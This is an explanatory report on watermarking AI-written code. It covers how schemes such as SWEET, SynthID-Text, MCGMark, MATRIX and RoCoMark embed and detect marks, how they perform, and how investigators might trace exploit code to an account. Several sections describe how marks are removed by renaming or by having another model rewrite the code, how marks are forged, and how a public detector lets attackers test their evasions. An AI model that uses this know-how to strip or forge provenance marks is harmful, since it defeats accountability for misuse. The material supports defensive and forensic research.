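1. A hash function combines the preceding token with a secret key and produces a number. The same input always gives the same number, but nobody can predict it without the key.
2. That number sets up a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
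3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If `<=` is green, `<` is red and each starts at 50%, the probability of `<=` rises to 88%. The lists change with the preceding token, so the scheme doesn't favour the same tokens throughout. Some versions hash several preceding tokens instead of one.

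To check a file, an investigator with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. This requires neither the model nor the prompt. Someone who wrote the file without knowing the lists would use green tokens only by chance, and the z-score measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- g is the number of green tokens in the file.
- T is the number of tokens the investigator counts.
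- γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, so γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance.
- The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from γT.

In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, γ is 0.25 and a passage has 36 tokens, so about 9 green tokens would be expected by chance. The passage contains 28, and the probability of that by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

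An investigator also needs a threshold. If the detector flags any text with a z-score above 4, it should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. With 200 tokens and γ at 0.5, a text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model write 200-token news passages with δ at 2, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorised text.

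### Why code is harder to mark than prose

Entropy measures how much choice the model has at a given position:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

If `<` and `<=` are equally likely, the choice between them has an entropy of 1 bit. After `if tickets < 1`, however, the next token is almost certain to be a colon. If the colon has a probability of 99.9% and one other token has the rest, the entropy is about 0.01 bits.

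Forced tokens like this cause two problems. A colon will be green about half the time by chance, whether or not the file is marked, so counting it adds noise but no evidence. Steering the model away from the colon can also break the program. If the colon is red and the alternative is green, δ = 2 raises the chance of a wrong token from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Over a hundred such positions, the chance of at least one mistake would rise from about 10% to 52%.

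A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but breaks more programs. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model should have written `sum` after `return`. Because `sum` was red and `mean` was green, the model wrote `mean` and the program failed. A slightly odd word would seldom matter so much in prose.

Some code is too predictable to carry a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up the numbers in a list. A person and a model would probably write this loop the same way, so a reader couldn't tell from the code which of them wrote it.

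Measurements confirm that models have little choice when they write some kinds of code. *EARL* (2025), a study of models that write hardware designs, examined more than 210,000 generated tokens and found almost no entropy in fixed syntax and more at words such as `if` and `begin`, which start a new piece of logic. Whether a given word was a free choice could depend on where it appeared. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) measured two recent models as they wrote standard mathematical routines in six programming languages and formats. One model's average entropy ranged from 0.058 to 0.099 per token, and the other's from 0.101 to 0.160. Whether the study measured entropy in bits or nats, these values are far below that of an even choice between two tokens, which is 1 bit or 0.69 nats. Textbook routines may be unusually predictable, though, so other programs could leave more choice.

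Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed an early watermark at OpenAI in 2022, is more optimistic. He argues in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that most code has "plenty of entropy" because programmers can vary names, spacing and the order of terms in a sum. Both views can be right, because a long program can have plenty of free choices in total even if it has few per line.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Dathathri, See and colleagues note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. The models best at writing exploits could therefore be among the hardest to watermark.

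### Marking only the real choices

Lee and colleagues' remedy, SWEET, leaves forced tokens unwatermarked. It calculates the entropy before each token and favours the green list only if the entropy is above a set threshold. The detector recalculates the entropies and applies the same z-score formula to only the tokens above the threshold.

Suppose a file has 200 tokens and γ is 0.5. If the model had a free choice at every position and picked green 80% of the time, 160 tokens would be green. If only 60 positions were free, the model would pick green at 48 of them, and about 70 of the 140 forced tokens would be green by chance, for a total of about 118. The table shows what a detector would find in each case, and how many of a million unmarked files would score at least as high.

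| Case | Tokens counted | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 tokens free | 200 | 160 | 100 | 8.5 | Practically none |
| 60 free, count everything | 200 | 118 | 100 | 2.5 | About 5,450 |
| 60 free, count only those | 60 | 48 | 30 | 4.6 | About 2 |

The file has the same 18 extra green tokens in the last two rows. Ignoring the 140 forced tokens makes those 18 much stronger evidence of a watermark, because it removes the chance variation that the forced tokens would add.

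The threshold has to be high enough to exclude forced tokens but low enough to leave enough free tokens for the test. If it were so high that only 15 of the 60 free tokens passed, and 12 of those were green, z would drop to 2.3.

The example's assumption that 80% of free tokens are green is also optimistic. When only a few tokens are likely, a random split can put all of them on the same list (*SSG*, 2026). With two equally good tokens and γ at 0.5, this happens half the time, and the watermark then cannot affect the choice between them. If all 60 free positions had two equally good tokens, δ = 2 would make only about 69% of the tokens green, and z would be 2.9 instead of 4.6. *SSG* therefore proposes dividing the likely tokens more evenly between the lists.

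A watermark is easier to detect in a longer file. If the share of free tokens stays the same, a file four times as long has twice the z-score. An exploit that chains several browser flaws might contain thousands of tokens, while a script for the ticketing bug could be shorter than this example. In three sets of programming exercises that Lee and colleagues used, human-written solutions averaged only 57 tokens. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content excludes text under 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University.

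### What the detector needs

Unlike the original green-list detector, SWEET's detector has to run a language model, because it counts only high-entropy tokens and must estimate which ones those are. Ideally it would also be given the original prompt, which affects the token probabilities, but an investigator who recovers an exploit from a damaged system usually won't have it. Lee and colleagues tried putting generic prompts in front of the code instead. This made detection less accurate, but still better than counting every token. Estimating the entropies with a smaller model from the same family reduced accuracy only slightly.

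Other researchers have tried to avoid this extra work or use more of the evidence. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) use a large collection of text to find tokens that many different tokens can follow. They place the mark only after these tokens, so the detector needs a list of them instead of a model. The EWD scheme gives higher-entropy tokens more weight instead of discarding tokens below a cutoff. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) argues that strict cutoffs leave room for improvement.

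The false-alarm figures in the table are approximate because they assume that chance scores follow a normal curve. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that this assumption can make false alarms look rarer than they are. For example, if each of the 200 tokens were an independent coin flip, 118 or more would be green in about 6,600 files per million, not the 5,450 given by the normal curve.

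Real tokens aren't independent either. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) tested samples of 4,000 unmarked texts, and their scores departed slightly but measurably from the normal curve. The problem is worse in code because code is repetitive. If a pair of tokens happens to count as green and a programmer uses it fifty times, her own work could look marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. A developer who wanted to promise two false alarms per million would still have to test the detector on several million unmarked programs.

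### Watermarks that leave the average output unchanged

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which is why it can damage code. Other schemes keep the probabilities and replace only the usual random numbers, using numbers computed from the key and the preceding tokens. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is exactly as likely as before, but someone with the key can check whether the token choices match the numbers. Aaronson's 2022 scheme works this way.

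So does SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. It chooses each token in a knockout tournament:

1. The key and the previous four tokens determine a set of scoring functions, one for each round. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
2. The software draws candidates at random using the model's own probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
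3. It pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher score in each pair goes through. A random draw breaks ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round under the next scoring function, until one token is left.

A one-round tournament shows why this leaves the average unchanged. Suppose each of the two candidates has a 50% chance of being `<` and a 50% chance of being `<=`. A quarter of the time both are `<`, a quarter of the time both are `<=`, and half the time there is one of each. If `<=` scores 1 and `<` scores 0, `<=` wins every mixed match and has a 75% chance overall. If the scores are reversed, `<=` has a 25% chance, and if they are equal, it has a 50% chance. These average out to 50%.

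In this example, the winning token still scores 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 for a token in unmarked text. The detector averages the scores over every token and every round. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence than one, but each round leaves less choice among tokens, and later rounds add less evidence.

When the next token has to be a colon, nearly all the candidates are colons, so a colon almost always wins whatever the scores are. The tournament keeps the model's probabilities intact on average, so it doesn't make a broken program more likely, as the green list can. But the colon's score is still a matter of chance and provides no evidence of the watermark, so low-entropy code is no easier to mark. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that the most efficient probability-preserving scheme it tested marked only 28% of programs.

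Google tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million Gemini responses, half with the watermark and half without. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed between the two halves by 0.02 percentage points or less, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make ordinary conversation noticeably worse for users, but the ratings weren't specifically about code, and many users would not notice a subtle bug before rating an answer.

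*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that no scheme with this guarantee can fully preserve the model's behaviour across many answers that use the same key. The same key and preceding tokens produce the same random numbers, so repeated answers to one prompt become more alike. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of variety between answers so that they can detect the mark.

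Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the supported models and includes the company's coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because choosing a different token would often break the code. Arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, can still carry the mark. Comments do nothing when the program runs, so a mark that sits mostly in them leaves the harmful code itself largely unmarked. Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify the user, though some schemes, such as *MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024), embed an account number.

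Cryptographers want a stronger guarantee, that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked from unmarked output, however many samples they collect. Christ, Gunn and Zamir produced the first scheme of this kind, but its mark survives only if a large block of text stays unchanged. Later schemes tolerate more changes but need more entropy, and the amount they need grows with vocabulary size.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a scheme that removes that dependence. The scheme needs a fixed share of the tokens in a long enough passage to have one bit of entropy each, and it can then survive random replacement of almost half the tokens. If one token in ten were an even choice between two options and the rest were forced, the average would be 0.1 bits per token, so even quite predictable code might qualify. But this is a theoretical result, and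 the passage might have to be far longer than most exploits.

### Whether a watermark can survive editing

Small edits weaken a watermark gradually. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green. If someone who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3. Code with only a few hundred free tokens can withstand far fewer such changes.

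A watermark is strong if an attacker can't remove it without making the output significantly worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark is strong in this sense if the attacker can judge an output's quality and make small random changes that often preserve it. The proof also assumes that repeating these changes many times leads efficiently to other good outputs.

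The argument is over how often real attackers meet those conditions. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested them on essays, journalism and creative writing. Even after hundreds of changes, a language model could still tell which of two originals a text came from, so the changes had not taken the text far enough from its source. The best automated judge of quality was also unreliable, scoring 77% on a standard accuracy measure. Attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or only about 10% counting just the cases where people found the text was still as good.

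These results are consistent with the theorem, but they show that its conditions were hard to meet for prose with the models of the time. The conditions may be easier to meet for code, because a programmer can test whether an edited program still works. Zhang and colleagues also expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve. They accept that weaker watermarks are still useful for identifying output that someone copies unchanged.

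## Watermarks designed for code and how they performed

Researchers have designed several watermarks specifically for code, which are added at different stages. For example, the ticketing patch rejects an order if `tickets < 1`. While the model writes that line, software could steer it towards `tickets <= 0` instead. Once the line is finished, a tool could change it to `1 > tickets`, which means the same thing. The model's developer could also train it to prefer certain ways of writing code, or the prompt could include an instruction to start variable names with certain letters.

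| When the mark is added | Who can add it | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| During generation | Whoever runs the model | The secret key and the model's tokenizer; some designs also need a language model or a trained network |
| By rewriting finished code | Anyone who handles the code before the user gets it | The secret key or rules, and code with valid syntax; some designs also need a trained network |
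| By training the model | Whoever can train the model | A detector trained alongside the model |
| By instructions in the prompt | Anyone who controls the prompt, such as a company that builds an app on someone else's model | The secret letters, and how often people normally use them |

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into a model's tokens.

### How MCGMark works

Ning and colleagues designed MCGMark in 2024 to trace malicious code to the account used to request it. It watermarks everything a model generates, because code that looks harmless can end up in malware.

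MCGMark adds its mark during generation. As in the green-list scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two groups, here called A and B, and the split keeps changing as the program grows. MCGMark writes the account number in binary, then makes the model pick its next token from group A to record a 1 or from group B to record a 0. It does this by adding a bonus to the score of every token in the required group. The bonus is as large as the gap between the model's highest and lowest token scores, so a token from that group then has the highest score.

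This rule alone would break programs, since the only token that makes sense is often in the wrong group. MCGMark makes an exception for tokens that are far more likely than the rest, using a standard statistical cutoff for outliers:

cutoff = Q3 + S × (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the probabilities below which a quarter and three quarters of the vocabulary fall, and the developer chooses the number S. If only one token is above the cutoff, the model may use it whichever group it is in. If several are, the key selects half of them.

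These exceptions cause errors in the account number. Suppose the next bit should be 1, but the program needs a colon and the colon is in group B. The model writes the colon, and a detector will read it as 0. MCGMark records these errors and then writes a second string of bits, with a 1 for every bit that came out wrong. The detector uses this string to flip the wrong bits back. Without these corrections, the detector could rarely read the watermark in tests.

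MCGMark's 24-bit watermark is split equally between an account number and correction bits, which leaves 12 bits for the number, enough for 4,096 accounts. The correction bits can't themselves be corrected, so while writing them the model has to choose tokens from the required group even when a better token is in the other one. Ning and colleagues accept that this can harm the code.

MCGMark puts no watermark bits in parts of a program that people can easily change without breaking it, such as comments, variable names, numbers and printed messages. It has to identify these parts while the model is still writing, so it relies on the text just generated. After words such as `if`, `for` or `print`, it skips the rest of the line, so in `if tickets < 1`, nothing after `if` would carry the mark. It also skips the contents of brackets and quotation marks, and lines that assign or compare values.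 If a line turns out to be unsuitable after it has put bits there, it repeats those bits later. When MCGMark reaches the end of the watermark, it starts again, so a long program can hold several copies.

### How MCGMark performed

Ning and colleagues wrote 406 prompts for malicious code, based on real cases of AI-written malware and on popular public malware projects. They gave the prompts to three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. With answers capped at 400 tokens, MCGMark embedded the whole watermark in an average of 85.2% of the programs.

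MCGMark's highest success rate was 88.9%, with DeepSeek-Coder. Of the 45 failures, 17 occurred because the program was too short, 25 because it consisted largely of parts that MCGMark skips, and 3 because the model refused the request. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, 21 of those 25 programs had enough room for the watermark, which would bring the success rate to about 94%.

MCGMark's detector correctly read 353 of the 361 watermarks in DeepSeek-Coder's output, so it succeeded on 86.9% of all 406 prompts. An earlier scheme, MPAC, reached 87.5% on the same prompts, so MCGMark has no clear advantage in detection.

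The evidence on code quality is weaker, because Ning and colleagues didn't test whether the marked programs worked. They used CodeBLEU, which rates how similar two programs are in wording and structure, from 0 to 1. Compared with their unmarked versions, programs marked by MCGMark scored 0.27, and those marked by three other schemes scored 0.16 to 0.21. These scores are low, but two quite different programs can both work. Ten developers also tried to pick out the marked program in 50 pairs and were right 47.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. The mark is evidently hard to see, but this test doesn't show whether the programs work.

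Ning and colleagues tested how well the watermark survived editing by making eight kinds of small change to each of 50 marked programs, three times per kind. The watermark survived 1,147 of the 1,200 edits, or 95.6%. Adding or removing comments never damaged it, while changes to assignments and comparisons did the most harm. The original green-list scheme survived 1,110 of the same edits, so the skipping rules helped only modestly. They did not test rewriting by another AI model, which would have been much harder for the watermark to survive.

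Ning and colleagues also left out human-written code, which they consider beyond the detector's scope. This is a serious gap, because an investigator won't know in advance whether a person or a model wrote a file. If the detector finds only one copy of a watermark, it reports whatever number it reads, so the result could link the code to an unrelated account.

MCGMark works only for Python, and it made the models seven to ten times slower. That delay would hardly be practical on every request to a commercial service, though a more efficient version might be possible.

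### Later marks added during generation

CODE ACROSTIC adds its watermark only after tokens that can be followed by many others. The watermark records only that a model wrote the code. Lin and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with automatic tests. A small DeepSeek-Coder model solved 87 of them without the watermark and 84 with it.

Detection depended heavily on the comments and explanations that models add to code. With this text included, the detector recognised 85.4% of answers marked with CODE ACROSTIC and 87.2% of those marked with SWEET, Lee and colleagues' scheme. On the code alone, it recognised 34.8% and 16.5%. Most of the apparent success in marking code therefore came from marking ordinary English. Making the mark stronger didn't solve the problem, because the setting with the highest detection rate, 59.2%, left the model able to solve only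 37.8% of the exercises.

Renamed variables cause a further problem for watermarks that carry a message. The detector usually works out which part of the message a token belongs to from the tokens just before it, so one changed name can make it misread the tokens that follow. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) instead uses the meaning of the code so far, which a small network learned to represent from pairs of programs that look different but do the same thing.

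SynMark embeds an 8-bit message in each program. On the CodeLlama model, it recovered 88.5% of the bits from unedited programs and 82.3% after every name had been changed, compared with 50% for guessing. But a message with one wrong bit can identify the wrong source. If errors were independent, all eight bits would be right in only 0.885^8, or about 38%, of unedited programs. SynMark reduced the share of exercises that CodeLlama solved from 22.0% to 19.7%, and DeepSeek-Coder's from 34.8% to 27.0%. The four other schemes in the same test caused larger drops.

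### Marks added to finished code

A tool that rewrites finished code has access to the whole program, so it can make only changes that should preserve its behaviour. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for places where a program could take either of two equivalent forms, such as a loop that Python can also express in one line. The form used at each place counts as a 0 or a 1. MATRIX then picks a combination that satisfies a secret set of equations, which require the number of 1s in certain groups of places to be odd or even. The detector checks whether the equations hold. Many combinations satisfy them, so two programs with the same mark needn't look alike. MATRIX also puts a second copy of the mark in the variable names, and the detector needs only one of the two copies.

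MATRIX, a watermarking method for code, detected an average of 99.20% of watermarked programs across five sets of programming exercise solutions written by GPT-4 and StarCoder. Adding the watermark hardly affected whether the programs worked. Pass rates fell by 0.14 percentage points on one set and did not fall on the others. After names in the code were randomly changed, MATRIX still detected 96% to 98.7% of programs.

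These results are impressive for a mark that carries so little information. The standard version holds only 2 bits of message, in a 4-bit error-correcting code. Only 70 of GPT-4's HumanEval solutions had room for this code. In programs with less room, MATRIX leaves out the error correction, and where only one or two places are suitable, it adds just a fixed mark for the organisation. A longer version carries 4 bits and fitted into 361 of 760 programs. On one set, MATRIX also wrongly flagged about 3% of unmarked programs. Requiring both copies of the mark to be present reduced that to zero, but the mark then goes undetected if either copy is lost.

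*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a watermark that carries a much longer message of 24 bits. That is enough for a four-character model name such as "gpt4", but the message doesn't identify the account. Each variable name carries 2 bits through its style, which can be `seat_count`, `seatCount`, `SeatCount` or `SEAT_COUNT`. Eight pairs of equivalent code forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, carry 1 bit each time they occur. A secret key assigns each of these places in the code to one bit of the message, and where several places share a bit, the majority decides. Extra check bits repair some of the remaining errors.

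Choi and colleagues tested this on 1,750 Python files. People had written 1,250 of them for programming contests, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 had written the rest. The detector recovered the name from every unedited file and found no mark in any of the unmarked versions. With zero false alarms in 1,750 files, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, far above the theoretical rate of one in 17 million.

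Longer files give each bit more votes, so the mark survives edits better in them. After eight variables were renamed, the mark survived in 97.6% of files in a group averaging 94 lines, but in only 1.6% of files in a group averaging 42 lines, which had room for less error correction. Changing the most common of the eight code forms throughout a file left 29.9% of marks readable in the 94-line group and 81.6% in a group averaging 463 lines. A short script for the ticketing bug might have no room for the mark.

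Choi and colleagues checked that all the marked files had valid syntax, but they didn't run tests on them. A marked program with valid syntax may still behave differently from the original. In Python, for example, a plus sign can join two pieces of text as well as add numbers, and swapping the pieces of text changes the result.

### When another model rewrites the code

Marks on finished code perform worst against AI rewriting. Choi and colleagues had five models refactor the marked files, meaning reorganise the code without changing what it does. The mark survived in 0% to 1.6% of files with the four stronger models and in 32.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly because that model often left parts of the code unchanged.

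They also prove that if a rewriter uses only what a program does and ignores how it is written, no mark in the names or syntax of the finished code can survive except by luck. But real models read the code they rewrite, and may keep some of its features. MATRIX still detected 51% to 54% of programs after GPT-4o had rewritten them, though this was a much easier task because only a few bits had to match, while the spread-spectrum detector had to recover all 24.

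*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) identifies recurring patterns in how models rewrite code and trains a network to place its mark where these rewrites are less likely to destroy it. In each round of training, a model rewrites the marked programs in new ways, and the network learns to read the mark anyway. The mark carries 4 bits, and more than 99.7% of marked programs passed their tests.

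After five models, including GPT-5.5, rewrote the marked code, RoCoMark recovered 75.3% of the watermark bits. Its detector requires all four bits to match. If errors were independent, that would happen in about 32% of the rewritten programs, compared with about 6% of unmarked programs if their bits were random. This is progress, but an investigator who checked 1,000 unrelated files would get about 60 false alarms.

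### Marks added by training or prompting

In *SWaRL*, Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to watermark its code. The model writes several programs for each exercise, and each program earns one reward for passing its tests and another for being recognisable to a detector. They also train the detector, so that it can still recognise the model's code as the model changes. The watermark records only whether the model wrote the code.

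The model watermarked with SWaRL solved more exercises than the unmarked one on all four test sets, for example 58.2% instead of 55.2% on HumanEval. But SWaRL's training also rewarded working programs, and the unmarked model didn't get this extra training, so the higher scores don't show that the watermark itself improves code. A fairer comparison would train both models the same way, except that the unmarked one would get no watermark reward.

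Javidnia and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random marked program a higher score than a random unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. SWaRL scored 0.725 on HumanEval, and 0.700 and 0.684 after two other models refactored the programs. Its scores fell less than SWEET's, but SWEET started higher and still scored slightly better after refactoring.

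A watermark trained into a model's weights is the only kind that could stay with an open-weight model after download, because whoever runs the model controls everything else. However, SWaRL's tests assume a hosted service and don't show whether the watermark would survive further training.

*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) watermarks code without access to the model's parameters or probabilities. It uses a secret key to choose a set of common letters and instructs the model to start variable names and comments with them. If the program fails its tests or contains too few of these letters, the model gets feedback and tries again, usually needing about two attempts. The detector counts the letters and calculates the probability of finding that many by chance.

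With a threshold that wrongly flags at most 1% of unmarked programs, PromptMark detected 64% to 97% of marked ones, depending on the exercises and on whether Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. 89% to 97% of the programs passed their tests, though retries with feedback would raise any model's pass rate. In a separate test, removing comments lowered AUROC from 0.983 to 0.946, and having another model paraphrase the code and rename variables lowered it to 0.714. PromptMark relies on the parts of a program that MCGMark avoids. Its detector also accepts only programs that pass their tests, and an investigator who recovers an exploit is unlikely to have tests for it.

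### Comparing the designs

| Design | Payload | Tested on | Effect on working programs | After edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCGMark | 12-bit account number | 406 prompts for malicious code | Not measured | Survived 95.6% of small edits |
| CODE ACROSTIC | Presence only | 164 exercises | 53.1% solved, down to 51.2% | Detection fell from 85% to 35% without comments |
| SynMark | 8 bits | 164 exercises | Down 2 to 8 points | 82–84% of bits correct after full renaming |
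| MATRIX | 2 or 4 bits | Three sets of exercises | Down 0 to 0.14 points | 96–99% detected after renaming, 51–54% after AI rewriting |
| Spread-spectrum | 24-bit model name | 1,750 files | Syntax checked only | 97.6% after eight renames in 94-line files, under 2% after rewriting by strong models |
| RoCoMark | 4 bits | Four sets of exercises | Over 99.7% pass | 75% of bits correct after AI rewriting |
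| SWaRL | Presence only | Four sets of exercises | Up 1 to 4 points, with extra training | AUROC 0.68–0.88 after AI refactoring |
| PromptMark | Presence only | Two sets of exercises | 89–97% pass, with retries | AUROC 0.95 without comments, 0.71 after paraphrasing |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because results depend heavily on the model and settings. On HumanEval, for example, Javidnia and colleagues found that SWEET cut the share of exercises solved from 55.2% to 42.0%, Nie and colleagues found a drop from 36.0% to 33.5%, and Lin and colleagues found a small rise.

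Tests of ACW, an older scheme that marks finished code, contradicted each other even more. Nie and colleagues still detected 72% of its marks after renaming, while Choi and colleagues detected none after renaming two variables. Nie and colleagues let ACW keep a record of the places it marked, which may explain much of the difference.

AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. Choi and colleagues retested STONE, a scheme that adds its mark during generation, and measured an AUROC of 0.869. At a 1% false-alarm rate, STONE caught only 42.8% of marked programs. SWaRL's AUROC was below 0.869 on three of its four test sets, so it might also miss most marked programs at that false-alarm rate.

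### What the tests leave out

All of these results are for Python, and most come from exercises that take a few dozen lines at most. SrcMarker, an earlier design that marks finished code, covers C, C++, Java and JavaScript. Attacks on browsers and operating systems often use these languages, so the Python results may not carry over to them. Only MCGMark's tests used requests for malicious code, and its main experiment stopped at 400 tokens.

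Real programs also mix code from several sources. Someone might paste one watermarked function into a project with thousands of lines of their own, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that unmarked code can interfere with their detector. MATRIX can't process a fragment with incomplete syntax. Javidnia and colleagues leave whole software projects and compiled code to future work.

None of the main tests measured whether a watermark could be detected in a compiled program. Compiling normally discards comments and many variable names, and different ways of writing the same line can produce identical machine instructions. Based on these experiments, investigators who recover only a compiled exploit have little reason to expect a readable watermark.

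Another limitation is that the watermarks added during generation or by training were tested on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than Astra or Fable and probably easier to watermark.

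## Tracing exploit code to a model or an account

Even when a watermark survives, it gives an investigator only a string of bits. Suppose the police have a copy of a script that someone used to steal credits from forty theatres. To find the thief through the script, they have to trace it to a provider (the company that runs the model), then to an account, and finally to a person.

| Step | What the police need | What can go wrong |
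|---|---|---|
| Recover the code | A readable copy | The attacker deleted it or left only a compiled program |
| Suspect a provider | A reason to ask one company and not another | The attacker used an open-weight model, or several models |
| Run the detector | A provider that marks code and will help | The provider marks nothing, or someone has rewritten the code |
| Read the payload | Every bit of the account number | A wrong bit points to another account |
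| Match it to stored logs | A record of what the account asked for | The provider has deleted the record or never kept one |
| Link the account to a person | Reliable identity details | The account is stolen, shared or in a false name |

The ticketing script is probably in Python, which usually runs from readable source code. Much of a browser exploit might reach the victim only as machine code, which is unlikely to hold a readable watermark. A decompiler can turn machine code back into something like source code, but it generates new names and layout, so it won't restore a watermark that was in the original names and layout.

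The police also have to work out which company to ask. Choi and colleagues propose a single detection service that holds every participating provider's key and tries each in turn. It could check a file against all the large providers' keys in under a second, at about 40 milliseconds per key. But each additional test raises the chance of a false match. If every detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked files, and their mistakes were independent, an unmarked file tested against ten of them would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match.

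Finding no watermark in a script reveals little about its origin. The script may have been written by a person, an open-weight model, or a hosted model whose provider adds no watermark. Another model may also have rewritten a watermarked script, which usually destroys the marks that researchers have tested.

If the detector returns an account number, the provider's records can show whether the user wanted a test for one program or a script for stealing from every theatre that uses it. But OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete unflagged records after about a month, so the records may be gone by the time someone discovers the exploit.

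The account can also lead to the wrong person. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, move from one free trial to the next and get anonymous access through intermediaries. When attackers use an intermediary, the account number might identify only that intermediary.

If each of the six steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 26% of the time. But the failures are probably correlated, because an attacker careful enough to rewrite the code is also likely to use a stolen account. Tracing should therefore work best against careless attackers.

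### How many accounts a payload can distinguish

A watermark with an n-bit payload can distinguish 2^n accounts, so 24 bits are enough for about 16.8 million. A service with 1.2 billion weekly users needs 31 bits, because 30 bits give only about 1.07 billion values and 31 give about 2.15 billion. It would need more bits if it had many inactive accounts or never reused the numbers of closed ones.

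Error correction increases the number of bits a watermark must carry. Choi and colleagues' main design adds 8 to 32 check bits to its 24-bit message, for a total of 32 to 56. MCGMark uses half of its 24 bits for error correction. At that ratio, a 31-bit account number would need 62 bits.

Short programs may not have room for many copies of each bit. In one group of Choi and colleagues' test files, a file had about 42 places that could carry part of the mark, too few for a 62-bit mark at one bit per place. Files in another group had about 137 places, or roughly two per bit. With only two copies of a bit, a single edit can make them differ, and the detector then has to rely on the error correction.

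A misread account number can also belong to another customer. With 31-bit numbers and 1.2 billion accounts, a randomly garbled number would match a real account about 56% of the time. With 40-bit numbers, only about one in 900 would, and the provider could dismiss the rest because they match no account. Check bits can similarly protect customers if the detector rejects readings with too many errors instead of guessing.

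A provider could avoid most of this by marking only the company and the model. Nie and colleagues designed MATRIX so that separate layers can carry these two facts. Each layer uses the whole watermark sequence, so the company's identity doesn't take space from the model's. The police would learn which company to ask, but would need other evidence to find the account.

### False accusations and forged marks

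An accurate watermark reading can still implicate an innocent person. Suppose the programmer at the ticketing company publishes a function that a model wrote for her, and the thief pastes it into his script. The detector correctly finds her account number, which shows that her account produced those lines but not that she was involved in the theft. Her request to the model might clear her, if the provider still has it.

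People can also forge marks. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) finds that methods tend to resist either removal or forgery, but not both. A mark that survives heavy editing also survives edits that turn harmless text into something malicious, which then seems to come from the provider. A digital signature resists forgery because any change to the content invalidates it, but anyone can delete it.

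The study concerns text, but the same conflict arises with code. A mark that survives renamed variables and a few new lines may also survive the addition of code that steals passwords. If the mark contains an account number, a forger could frame a particular customer. Nie and colleagues add that some schemes leave the same patterns in every marked program, which outsiders could learn to recognise and copy.

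A watermark is therefore more useful as a lead than as proof of guilt. Police might use it to decide which records to request, then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the code, such as where the money went.

### Who should hold the key

Many watermarks use the same secret key to add the mark and to read it. Someone who steals the key could forge or remove marks much more easily, which is a good reason to give it to as few people as possible.

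If only the provider has the key, investigators have to trust the provider's result, and a company may be reluctant to confirm that its model wrote a damaging exploit. An independent laboratory could repeat the test under supervision. The shared service that Choi and colleagues propose would also be more independent, but anyone who broke into it might get every provider's key.

The provider could keep the list of account holders separate from the detector. The police could then check whether a script carries a mark without learning whose account it came from, and would need a court order or similar authority to get the name.

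There is also a dispute over whether the detector should be public. A public detector lets anyone, including the accused, check an accusation, but an attacker can also use it to check whether edited code still carries the mark. Choi and colleagues call this the detection dilemma and consider it unresolved. Cryptographic proofs can show that a detector ran correctly without revealing the key, but the attacker still learns whether the mark was detected. Choi and colleagues therefore keep detection with the provider, and suggest limiting queries and watching for repeated ones.

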